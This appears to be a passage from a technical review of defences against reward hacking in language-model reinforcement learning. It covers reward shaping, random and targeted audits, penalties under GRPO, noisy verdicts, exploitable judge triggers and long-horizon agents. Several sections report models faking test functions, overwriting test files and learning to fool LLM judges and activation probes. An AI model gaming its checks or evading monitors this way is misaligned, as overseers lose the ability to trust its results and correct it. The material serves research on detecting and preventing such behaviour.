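Another remedy for extreme scores is to limit the reward. The bound on the gain from gaming already depends on a maximum reward B, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to set such a limit during training. They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

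R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the starting model. An answer that scores 4 points above the reference gets 0.48 more reward than the reference, and another 4 points add only 0.02. Fu and colleagues call this method PAR (Preference as Reward), because R is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference.

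They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second model, the critic, to predict rewards. A separate language model then compared its answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length:

| Reward used in training | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a similar S-shaped curve, with no lower limit | 47.6% |
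| Score from a reward model that averages five others | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

A limit alone was not enough, since clipping did as badly as the raw score. This may be because the clipping range moves up with the average, which lets the model keep raising its reward by pushing all its scores higher.

PAR may also work mainly by making training more stable. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Qwen3-4B showed no clear reward hacking with either reward. Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is keeping the model good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

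Levelling off can also distort a reward that was accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose rare, huge gains and losses are real. If the developer clips them, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

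## Random audits and penalties during training

Smoothing can stop an agent from gaming its reward only if gaming already has some downside for the agent. Random audits can provide one. The overseer checks every answer with a method that uses few resources, rechecks a random share of the passing answers with a more reliable method, and penalises any that fail the second check.

An audit can also show which accepted answers are wrong. The cheap verdicts alone can't, as Moya and colleagues proved.

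### How often the overseer has to audit

Suppose a passing answer gets a reward of a, a failing one gets b, and a gamed answer that the audit catches gets c. If the overseer audits passing answers with probability p, a gamed answer earns a − p(a − c) on average. An agent that would otherwise fail has no reason to game its reward when

p · (a − c) ≥ a − b

In words, the audit probability times the loss if caught must at least equal the gain from gaming.

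Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems with rewards of a = 3.5 for passing, b = 0.5 for failing and c = −2.5 for being caught gaming, and audited a third of the passing answers. These values imply that a gamed answer still averages 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52, about three times the reward for failing. An uncaught gamed answer earns 3 more than failing, and being caught loses 6, so gaming breaks even with failing when half of the passing answers are audited at random.

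At any audit rate below 50%, an agent gains from supplying a fake test function, however capable it is, because it can add one to an honest attempt. An agent that solves 40% of the problems earns 1.7 on average from honest attempts, which is more than the 1.52 it would average by relying on the fake test function alone. But it does better by combining the two. If its solution is right, the audit finds nothing wrong and the agent keeps the 3.5. If the solution is wrong, the agent averages 1.52 instead of 0.5.

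A smooth pass mark reduces the gain from faking, so a lower audit rate is enough to deter it. In the example with 100 checks, an agent could gain at most 1 from five fakes before smoothing and at most 0.25 after. If an agent loses 2 when caught, the required audit rate falls from 50% to 12.5%.

### Random audits against targeted ones

In the LeetCode experiments, a Qwen3-4B model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every training step. The cheap check called a function named run_tests, which an answer could replace with its own version. The strong check ran the problem's real tests. Li and colleagues started from a model that already gamed 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps under different audit rules:

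| Answers audited | Reward if caught | Share of answers gamed in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third of passing answers, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third of passing answers, in randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third of passing answers, in the groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| Every passing answer | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| Every passing answer | −2.5 | 0% |

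Random audits left gaming close to its level without audits, as expected from the deterrence condition for an audit rate below 50%. A targeted design, which started with the groups that had the fewest passes, nearly eliminated gaming within about ten steps. It also used about half as many strong checks as auditing random groups, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once gaming had nearly stopped. Across three runs of each design, the models trained with random group audits gamed 49% to 62% of their answers on new problems, compared with at most 0.3% for the targeted design.

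The order matters because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of 16, a gamed answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, but only 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. A strong check therefore corrects a larger push towards gaming in a group with few passes. It was also more likely to find a gamed answer there. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found one, compared with 44% to 46% of the checks in random groups. The overseer audits every passing answer in the groups it selects, so the audit rate is 100% where a gamed answer would gain the largest advantage.

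Targeting audits at the groups with the lowest pass rates did not help when a caught answer got the same reward as a failing one. In single runs with eight audited groups per step, 46% of late answers were gamed with targeted audits and 42% with random ones. Lowering the reward for a caught answer from 0.5 to −2.5 cut the share with targeted audits to 0.04%. If all the passing answers in a group are gamed and the overseer gives them 0.5, every answer in the group has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. Rewards of −2.5 exactly reverse the advantages, so the update pushes the model away from gaming as hard as it would have pushed towards it without the audit.

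The second test used *Countdown-Code*, an environment by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026). The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It submits both the solution file and the test file, so it can cheat by changing the target or the test. With 28% of passing answers audited, the model was gaming 50% of answers by the end of one run with random groups, and 0.1% by the end of the matching run with low-pass groups.

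Khalifa and colleagues also give a reason to audit data from before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these had passed the basic test, although about 1.2% cheated. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on these solutions, it cheated in 96% of its answers after the same reinforcement learning.

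### Limits of a larger penalty

The deterrence condition implies that an overseer can audit less if it punishes more. This approach worked poorly for Li and colleagues. With an audit budget of 10% instead of 33%, even the targeted design left more than 40% of late answers gamed. Cutting the reward for a caught answer to −11.5 held gaming down for about 15 steps, but gaming then rose again and reached 45% when they continued the run.

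GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is part of the reason. Take a group whose passing answers are all gamed and whose other answers all get 0.5. Once the overseer has audited the whole group, any reward below 0.5 for the gamed answers reverses their advantages, and the division removes almost all trace of how far below it was. With random audits of whole groups at rate p, the average advantage of a gamed answer is then

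(1 − 2p) · A

where A is its advantage without an audit. Random audits of such groups break even at 50% whatever the penalty.

Li and colleagues tried random group audits at a rate of 40% with the −11.5 penalty. A gamed answer then earns −2.5 on average, far less than an honest failure, yet gaming persisted in both runs. Meeting the deterrence condition on average rewards is therefore not enough to stop gaming under GRPO. The sum of the advantages that gamed answers would receive at the start of a run was a better predictor. Its sign correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether the audits would suppress gaming, including 13 of the 16 runs for which they had recorded their prediction in advance.

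### The average update and its noise

The analysis is simpler with centred advantages, which leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO. An answer's advantage is then a plain sum of rewards with fixed weights, so its average depends only on the average rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that an audit rule affects the expected update only through

p · (c − a)

for each gamed answer, where p is that answer's chance of an audit. Auditing a third of the answers with a penalty reward of −2.5 lowers the average reward for gaming by 1.98. Auditing 13.2% with −11.5 does exactly the same, and so does deducting 1.98 from every gamed answer, if the overseer could recognise them all. It also makes no difference to the expected update whether the overseer draws single answers or whole groups.

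Rare audits with a large penalty do make training noisier than frequent audits with a small penalty, because they cause occasional very large updates. The result applies to the gradient before an optimizer such as Adam converts it into changes to the model's weights. That conversion is not linear, so noise can affect where training ends up as well as how smoothly it gets there.

### Inverse-probability corrections

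An overseer that audits 28% of the answers can let each one it catches stand in for those it didn't check, by dividing the correction by the audit probability. Survey statisticians have used this idea since the 1950s. A caught answer gets

a + (c − a) / p

In Countdown-Code, where a = 1.2 and c = −0.8, this comes to 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. A gamed answer then averages −0.8, the same as if the overseer had audited every answer. The deterrence condition therefore holds at an audit rate well below 50%.

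Random audits with penalties work as intended only when advantages are centred but not divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four gamed answers and four honest failures, and the audit catches one of the gamed ones. With the division, the caught answer has an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught ones have +0.59 and the honest failures have +0.17. No advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47, so a larger penalty would barely lower the caught answer's advantage. The penalty also lowers the group's mean, which gives every other answer a positive advantage, with the largest going to the uncaught gamed answers. Averaged over the possible audits, the penalty roughly cancels the push towards gaming in this group, whereas a full audit would reverse it. In one training run of each kind, 19% of late answers were gamed with the division and 0.8% without it.

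Even without the division, models trained with this method solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with low-pass audits, although the method kept late gaming below 1% in all three runs. Unfinished answers don't explain the gap, because letting the models continue the 1,779 answers they had run out of space for made only 9 of them correct.

Li and colleagues also tested a correction that adjusts the advantages of whole groups and has the same expected update as a full audit. It ended 8.0 to 11.5 points below the low-pass design, while a full audit stayed within about two points of that design, so the noise of the audits seems to be responsible for the gap. When they shifted the group correction's audits towards groups with few passes, one run recovered 6.8 points. The low-pass design has a different expected update from a full audit, but it produced models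 that were about as accurate with 28% of the strong checks.

Moya and colleagues apply the correction to the update instead of the reward. They estimate which change to the model would make the audited errors less likely, and remove the part of that change that would affect the overall rate of acceptance. The rest of the change shifts probability from gamed answers to correct ones. They prove that gaming becomes less likely at a given moment if the audits cover every kind of gamed answer the model gives and the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards gaming.

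One test of the method used a small model that had to replace a string of digits, with a check that looked only at the last two. Ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the overseer audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The method did not transfer well to Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step, and gaming rose to 65% in a version adapted by Li and colleagues. That adaptation lacks the original's guarantees, so the result is better evidence about the difficulty of applying the method than about the theory.

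### Monitors that make mistakes

Strong checks are often unavailable, and a developer may have only a monitor, which flags suspicious answers but makes mistakes. Suppose it flags a gamed answer with probability d and an honest one with probability f, and each flag costs L. Gaming then pays less than honest failure only if

(d − f) · L ≥ a − b

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the same kind of LeetCode task, with a penalty of 3. They calculate that if the monitor is right 90% of the time, gaming earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, since the model solved about 35% of problems when gaming began to spread. But on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 because of false alarms. Gaming therefore still earns more than honesty on any problem the model solves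 less than a fifth of the time. A penalty of 3.75 would remove this advantage, but honest answers flagged by mistake would lose more.

Easier problems also reduced gaming in the experiments. Without any monitor, gaming took over in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. When honest answers pass, a gamed answer in the same group has a smaller advantage.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time by flipping correct labels at random. These did as well as, or better than, real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. The real monitors were either a language model acting as judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Their errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit, unlike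 random errors.

The judge was easier to fool when a gamed answer came with an explanation. Under the judge's penalties, the share of gamed answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Against the probe, the model first found gamed answers that the probe already missed, and later changed its internal activations so that the probe missed more. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three of the runs, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Drawing a judge at random for each answer would therefore have given limited protection.

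A developer can also screen out flagged answers, dropping them from the update instead of penalising them. A flagged answer then has no effect on the model, but a gamed answer that escapes detection still makes gaming more likely. Screening can therefore weaken the push towards gaming but not reverse it. Its benefit is that it gives the model less feedback about the monitor. In the experiments, screening with a probe prevented the change in internal activations, although some models still gamed their rewards through mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

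Penalties have to be strong enough to change the model's behavior without dominating the reward. Small or infrequent penalties failed because the model kept gaming its reward despite them. Larger ones suppressed gaming more often but made the model more likely to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and twice the usual size, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

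Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a better judge or screening with the probe. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, both monitors cut this behaviour by more than 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where invented facts raised the score, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points, but the probe by only 9.

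### Auditing more where a false claim pays more

Governments face a similar problem with benefit claims and taxes. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an auditor that announces how often it will check each type of claim. A false claim of type k earns pay(k) − p(k) · pen(k), where p(k) is the audit probability and pen(k) is the fine. They assume that people who are indifferent between options choose the one that is worst for the auditor.

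That assumption makes it risky to audit at exactly the break-even rate. In one of their examples, an honest claim earns 1, a false claim earns 2 and the fine is 4, so lying and honesty are equally good at an audit rate of 25%. In the worst case, everyone who can lie at that rate does, and the auditor's result is 0.25. At a slightly higher rate nobody lies, and the result is close to 1.875. An overseer should therefore set the audit rate somewhat above break-even.

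When claims differ in value, the best policy makes every false claim almost equally unattractive. To leave a liar with at most u, the auditor checks claims at a rate of

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

With a fine of 4 and u = 0.5, the overseer would audit 12.5% of the claims that earn a reward of 1, 37.5% of those that earn 2, and 62.5% of those that earn 3. Auditing groups with low pass rates first follows the same logic, since a gamed answer gains most there.

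Das and colleagues also prove that higher fines never hurt the auditor, because doubling every fine achieves the same deterrence with half as many audits. In training, false alarms and division by the standard deviation both weaken that argument. They also show that, as long as fines don't grow proportionally faster than payments, the auditor gains nothing by first counting how many people make each claim. For Li and colleagues, counting the passes first was decisive. The results probably differ because each claim in the theory has a fixed payment, whereas in GRPO the value of a gamed answer depends on how many others in its group pass.

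### Rare audits at every level

An overseer may have several levels, such as a quick test, a language model that reviews suspicious answers, and a person who settles disputes. If each level receives only the cases that the level below flags, a trick that gets past the quick test never reaches a level that could detect it. Each level should also receive a small random sample of the cases that the level below accepted. Random selection also leaves no pattern for an agent to find if it tries to learn the grading rules.

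Random audits can be useful even when they are too rare to deter gaming. If the developer audits 1% of answers, the penalty must be a hundred times as large as the gain from gaming to deter it. But suppose the model writes 256 answers per step and a new trick appears in 1% of them. Auditing a random 1% of all answers has a 92% chance of catching the trick at least once within 100 steps. The developer can then repair the test that the trick exploits, which removes the gain.

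All of this depends on having a stronger check that the agent can't fool. Moya and colleagues assume that an audit reveals whether an answer is correct, and Das and colleagues that it exposes every false claim. If an audit misses a share m of gamed answers, the deterrence condition becomes

p · (1 − m) · (a − c) ≥ a − b

With the rewards used in the LeetCode experiments, even auditing every passing answer no longer deters gaming once the audit misses more than half of the gamed answers. Training can also raise m, because tricks that the audit misses keep earning the reward, as happened with the monitors. Li and colleagues expect the same to happen with a strong check that has blind spots. Their experiments don't test this, since in both tasks the strong check was easy to run and they treated its verdicts as correct.

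## What noise costs the learner and what it hides

Randomly flipping verdicts weakens the signal from honest work as well as from fakes, so a model needs more verdicts to average out the noise.

### How many more verdicts a learner needs

Suppose an overseer has to report each pass/fail verdict with ε-differential privacy, with one verdict as the unit. It can report the true verdict with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), since the ratio of the two is exactly e^ε. An answer that passes with probability r then has an expected reward of

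1/(e^ε + 1) + t · r, where t = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Here t is the factor 1 − 2p, written in terms of ε. Flips shrink every difference between answers by this factor. The same factor caps the gain from a false report, so using flips to lower the cap removes an equal share of the signal from good work.

The average of n verdicts has a standard error of √(v/n), where v is the variance of one verdict. If a difference shrinks to a fraction t of its original size, detecting it with the same confidence requires the standard error to shrink to the same fraction. If v stays the same, n must therefore grow by a factor of 1/t².

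Rad and colleagues give the variance of a noisy verdict, v, as q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that end up with the reward. For answers that pass half the time, v is 1/4 with or without the flips. When passes are rare, the flips raise v. For an answer that passes 1% of the time, flips at ε = 1 raise it from 0.01 to 0.20.

| ε | Verdicts flipped | Gain from turning a fail into a pass | Verdicts needed at a 50% pass rate | Verdicts needed at a 1% pass rate |
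|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 1.7× | 19× |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.46 | 4.7× | 94× |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.24 | 17× | 397× |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 401× | about 10,000× |

The last column describes hard questions, where a model has only a few successes to learn from.

An overseer that gives the average reward every time, instead of drawing a verdict at random, avoids this problem. The differences in reward are still smaller, but they contain no noise. A developer using Dr. GRPO can compensate with a larger learning rate, though that would also restore the push towards gaming.

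### Private learning from human preferences

The same factor appears in proofs about learning from human ratings. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study labellers who compare two answers and randomly flip their choice before reporting it. In the analysis, n such comparisons count as t²n clean ones. Performance is measured as reward minus a drift penalty. For ε up to 1, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to 1/((e^ε − 1)²n). The paper also proves that, with enough data, no method that receives only privatised labels can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

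They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 38,821 comparisons. The second column below applies their formula to that number:

| ε | Equivalent number of clean comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |

Training at ε = 0.1 produced no improvement. A model trained on clean labels reached 70.4%, but its training method was different, so noise may not explain all of the remaining gap.

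Noise costs much less when the developer adds it to the training of the reward model instead of to every label. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, prove that the shortfall is then at most of the order of

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where d is the number of features the reward model uses. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it is 1/(nε²) times the first. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, privacy adds about 1%, leaving aside constants and logarithms, whereas flipping every label would leave the equivalent of 25 comparisons. Cho and Sun prove a matching lower bound for n above roughly d/ε. Their analysis assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and somebody has to be trusted with the raw comparisons. An overseer that trains its own reward model already has them.

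Which model gets the noise also matters. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong drift penalty, Cho and Sun's method reduced the policy's shortfall to 43% of its starting level. Adding the noise to the policy's own updates instead raised the shortfall to 480% of its starting level.

Wu and colleagues protect a labeller's choice, and Cho and Sun protect a user's whole record, including the prompt and both answers. Guarantees for training data, including these two, don't cover an AI's gain from a flaw in the finished reward model.

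### How much random error training tolerates

In training on automatic checks, random errors have often done less damage than one might expect from the table of sample requirements. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that such errors mostly slow learning. The figures below come from that review and from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). J is again the rate at which the overseer accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones.

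| Errors | Model and task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts reversed in 10% of groups | Qwen3 8B, Python | 0.1 |
| All verdicts reversed in 30% of groups | Qwen3 8B, Python | 2.0 |
| 10% of answers reversed singly | Qwen3 8B, Python | 2.1 |
| 10% of test results reversed singly | Qwen3 8B, Python | 3.2 |
| All verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 |
| J = 0.3, mostly false rejections | Qwen2.5 3B, Python | 4.8 |
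| J = 0.3, mostly false passes | Qwen2.5 3B, Python | 6.2 |

The small losses are uncertain. With 20% of groups reversed, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point, but they had only 90 test problems, and their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing all the verdicts in a group does less damage than flipping verdicts individually, because it turns every advantage A into −A without changing the group's standard deviation. If each group is reversed with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p)A. In a large group where one answer in eight passes, reversing a quarter of the groups leaves an expected advantage gap of 1.51 between passing and failing answers under GRPO, compared with 1.08 when a quarter of the verdicts are flipped individually. But an overseer that needs differential privacy for each verdict has to flip them individually,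 because reversing a whole group still shows which answers received the same verdict.

Some models tolerate much less noise. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were wrong, although J was still 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a drift penalty, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

These results leave a narrow range for deliberate flipping. A flip rate of 30% corresponds to ε = 0.85 and still leaves a faked pass worth 0.4 of the full reward. A rate of 40% reduces that to 0.2, but Plesner and colleagues' model did substantially worse at that rate. Capping the gain at 0.05 would require a rate of 47.5%, close to the 50% at which the verdicts carry no information.

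### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on something in the answer, so a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

In one version, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with the word and mostly went on to reason correctly, but they stopped improving too early. In another, the word was "python", and the models learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented output. *Checking the Checkers* gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

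To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. If the average is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good answers, and rewarding it leads to a plateau. If the average is negative and the trigger is common from the start, accuracy collapses. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears before training can amplify it.

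A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training turns out. Egashira and colleagues tried one checker that passed wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and another that passed them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

False rejections did less harm because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

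*Checking the Checkers* also mentions a trigger in this setting that worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it. A designer of smoothed rewards would hope for this result. However, a correct answer in this experiment still earned the full reward, whereas random flips would have reduced the value of both the correct answer and the trigger.

Errors in real judges can grow in the same way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three rejected 39% of the new marks at the first check and 65% by the end. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted criteria in only 10.3% of its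 decisions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new marks that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. Larger models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge exploited it just as much.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the errors that occur naturally in a standard set of Python tests, with no planted trigger. In three model families, the share of false passes stayed flat or fell during training. Even so, close to half of the reward from these passes went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. A developer could find those tasks in advance and repair their tests.

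### Fitting the sample instead of the task

An overseer can also apply the right rule to too few cases. A fixed set of hidden tests is only a sample of the inputs a program might face, and a model that gets verdicts on thousands of programs can overfit to that sample. Analysts who try many ideas on one data set can overfit in the same way, and differential privacy helps limit this.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training records, another 10,000 held back for testing, and 10,000 attributes per record. The labels were random, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. A simulated analyst kept about 500 attributes that happened to have fairly large correlations with the labels, in the same direction, in both sets. Each attribute's correlation with the held-back labels was only about 0.015, but a classifier that combined all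 500 in a vote was right on 63% of the held-back records.

Privacy prevents this for the same reason that it limits the gain from lying. Suppose a procedure examines the held-back records with ε-differential privacy, with one record as the unit, and then chooses a classifier. Let φ be 1 if the classifier is right about a record and 0 if it is wrong. Exchanging one held-back record for a new one from the same population makes no choice of classifier more than e^ε times as likely. The earlier derivation then applies with φ in place of the reward:

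E[φ on a held-back record] − E[φ on a new record] ≤ tanh(ε/2)

For ε = 0.1, the held-back records can overstate accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on average.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that uses its privacy budget only when a classifier's scores on the training and held-back records differ by more than a threshold with some noise added. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back records. Otherwise it returns the held-back score plus noise and deducts one from the budget. The number of records required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and with the square root of the number of questions for which the difference exceeds the threshold. In the example with random labels, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

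Leaderboards for machine learning competitions allow a simpler attack. Suppose the organiser holds 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote matches about 61% of the hidden labels without any knowledge of the task.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) stops this by releasing less information. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score. With a step of η, the organiser can announce at most 1/η improvements, so even a long series of submissions can produce only a limited number of different score histories. For k submissions and n labels, the best announced score is accurate to within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

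An overseer could apply this idea to a hidden test suite, but training on such a reward would be slow because the model would learn nothing from most of its answers.

No efficient method can protect a sample indefinitely. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that an analyst who adapts each question to the previous answers can defeat any efficient method with about n³ questions, where n is the number of records in the sample. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered this to about n², roughly the number that known methods can handle. Both proofs rely on a standard cryptographic assumption. The analyst uses the answers to work out which records are in the sample, then asks a question that is true of those records and false of most others.

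With 100 hidden tests, n² is 10,000, and a long training run on a single task could exceed that. Ordinary training is unlikely to follow such a worst-case strategy, and a developer who can generate new tests avoids the problem.

### When more verdicts reveal nothing

These methods keep an overseer's scores on its sample close to the scores it would give on new cases, but they don't help when its scoring rule is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought process:" because the judge accepted that phrase as a correct answer. The judge would accept it on new questions too, so there is no gap between the sample and the population for privacy to reduce.

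Moya and colleagues prove that the verdicts cannot show whether the AI is gaming its reward in this situation. Their proof compares two worlds with the same overseer, starting model and training method. In the first, every accepted answer is correct. In the second, some accepted answers are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so each possible training record is as likely in one world as in the other. An alarm that relies on the training record and detects gaming 90% of the time in the second world therefore also goes off 90% of the time in the first, where there is no gaming.

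A developer can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For any accepted answer, there are two possible worlds with identical records, and the answer is correct in only one of them. Any method of classifying the answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. The record in these proofs includes the model's probabilities and gradients as well as every verdict, so better logging would not help, and neither would more verdicts from the same overseer.

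The proofs assume a fixed overseer that never rejects a correct answer, and they treat any combination of right and wrong among the accepted answers as possible. A person who reads a program and sees that it overwrites the test file can rule out most of those combinations, but only by using information that the verdicts don't contain. An audit provides the same kind of information, though correcting the reward from a small share of audited answers adds its own noise.

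### Predicting which loophole a model will exploit first

A developer who already knows a judge's loopholes can often predict which one training will amplify first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With N answers per training step, this gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind, which they call its exposure:

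exposure = N · (share of answers with the pattern) · (false-pass rate)

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns, such as a lone "{" or a bare statement that the answer is correct, on seven judges. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced these patterns by itself, so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained each pattern at a rate between 0.3% and 4%.

The model came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6. In another test with two patterns, the judge accepted one 61% of the time and the other 90% of the time. The model produced the less accepted pattern at least 3.6 times as often as the other, and exploited it first in both runs.

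In the main runs, patterns took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards each, and none with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold within the 300 steps. Without the special fine-tuning, every pattern's exposure was below 0.03 rewards per step. At that rate, a pattern would need at least 7,800 steps to earn 234 rewards, so the absence of gaming in a short run is weak evidence that a much longer run would also be free of it.

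All the exploitation happened on hard questions. On these questions, the judges accepted about a fifth of the early answers, and an accepted fake had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, they accepted nearly two thirds, and an accepted fake's advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

Lyu and colleagues also give a refined score that takes this into account:

(share of answers with the pattern) · (f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

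where f is the pattern's false-pass rate and q₀ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts at the start. It too ranked the first exploited pattern highest in all 12 runs. If an overseer flips its verdicts with probability p, f − q₀ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p for every pattern, and the denominator changes equally for all of them. By this score, random flips would delay the first exploit but would not change which pattern it is.

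Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and the judge usually accepted the second more often. In the tests with only two patterns, this happened even when the second had started with an exposure as low as 0.89. Repairing only the most exposed loophole also does little to delay exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern in two runs and repeated the training, the learner exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

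## Agents that plan across many evaluations

Most of the limits described so far apply to a single evaluation, but an AI in training goes through many thousands. A long-horizon agent may accept a loss in one evaluation for a gain in later ones. Small gains can then add up, one manipulation can affect many later verdicts, and the agent can learn how the overseer works or even predict its random draws.

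### How small gains add up

Suppose an overseer reports each pass/fail verdict with ε = 0.01, and an agent fakes one result in each of 1,000 evaluations. Each fake gains at most 0.005 of the full reward, so together they gain at most 5 out of a possible 1,000. If the agent has to give up more than 0.005 for each fake, it has no more reason to fake results in a long series than in a single evaluation. The length matters when the agent has to give something up only once. For example, finding a bug that works in every evaluation might take effort worth 1 unit of reward, which is far more than one fake could gain but less than the 5 units that 1,000 fakes could gain.

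The guarantee weakens further when one decision depends on all the verdicts together, for example if a developer releases a model that passes more than half of 1,000 tests. The ε that matters then is the one for the whole series. By the basic composition rule, k verdicts with parameter ε have a total of kε, which is 10 in this example. The advanced rule gives a smaller total,

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

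provided that the designer lets probabilities exceed the factor e^ε′ by a tiny added amount δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is about 1.76. By the tanh bound, that still allows a gain of 0.71B, where B is now what the release is worth to the agent.

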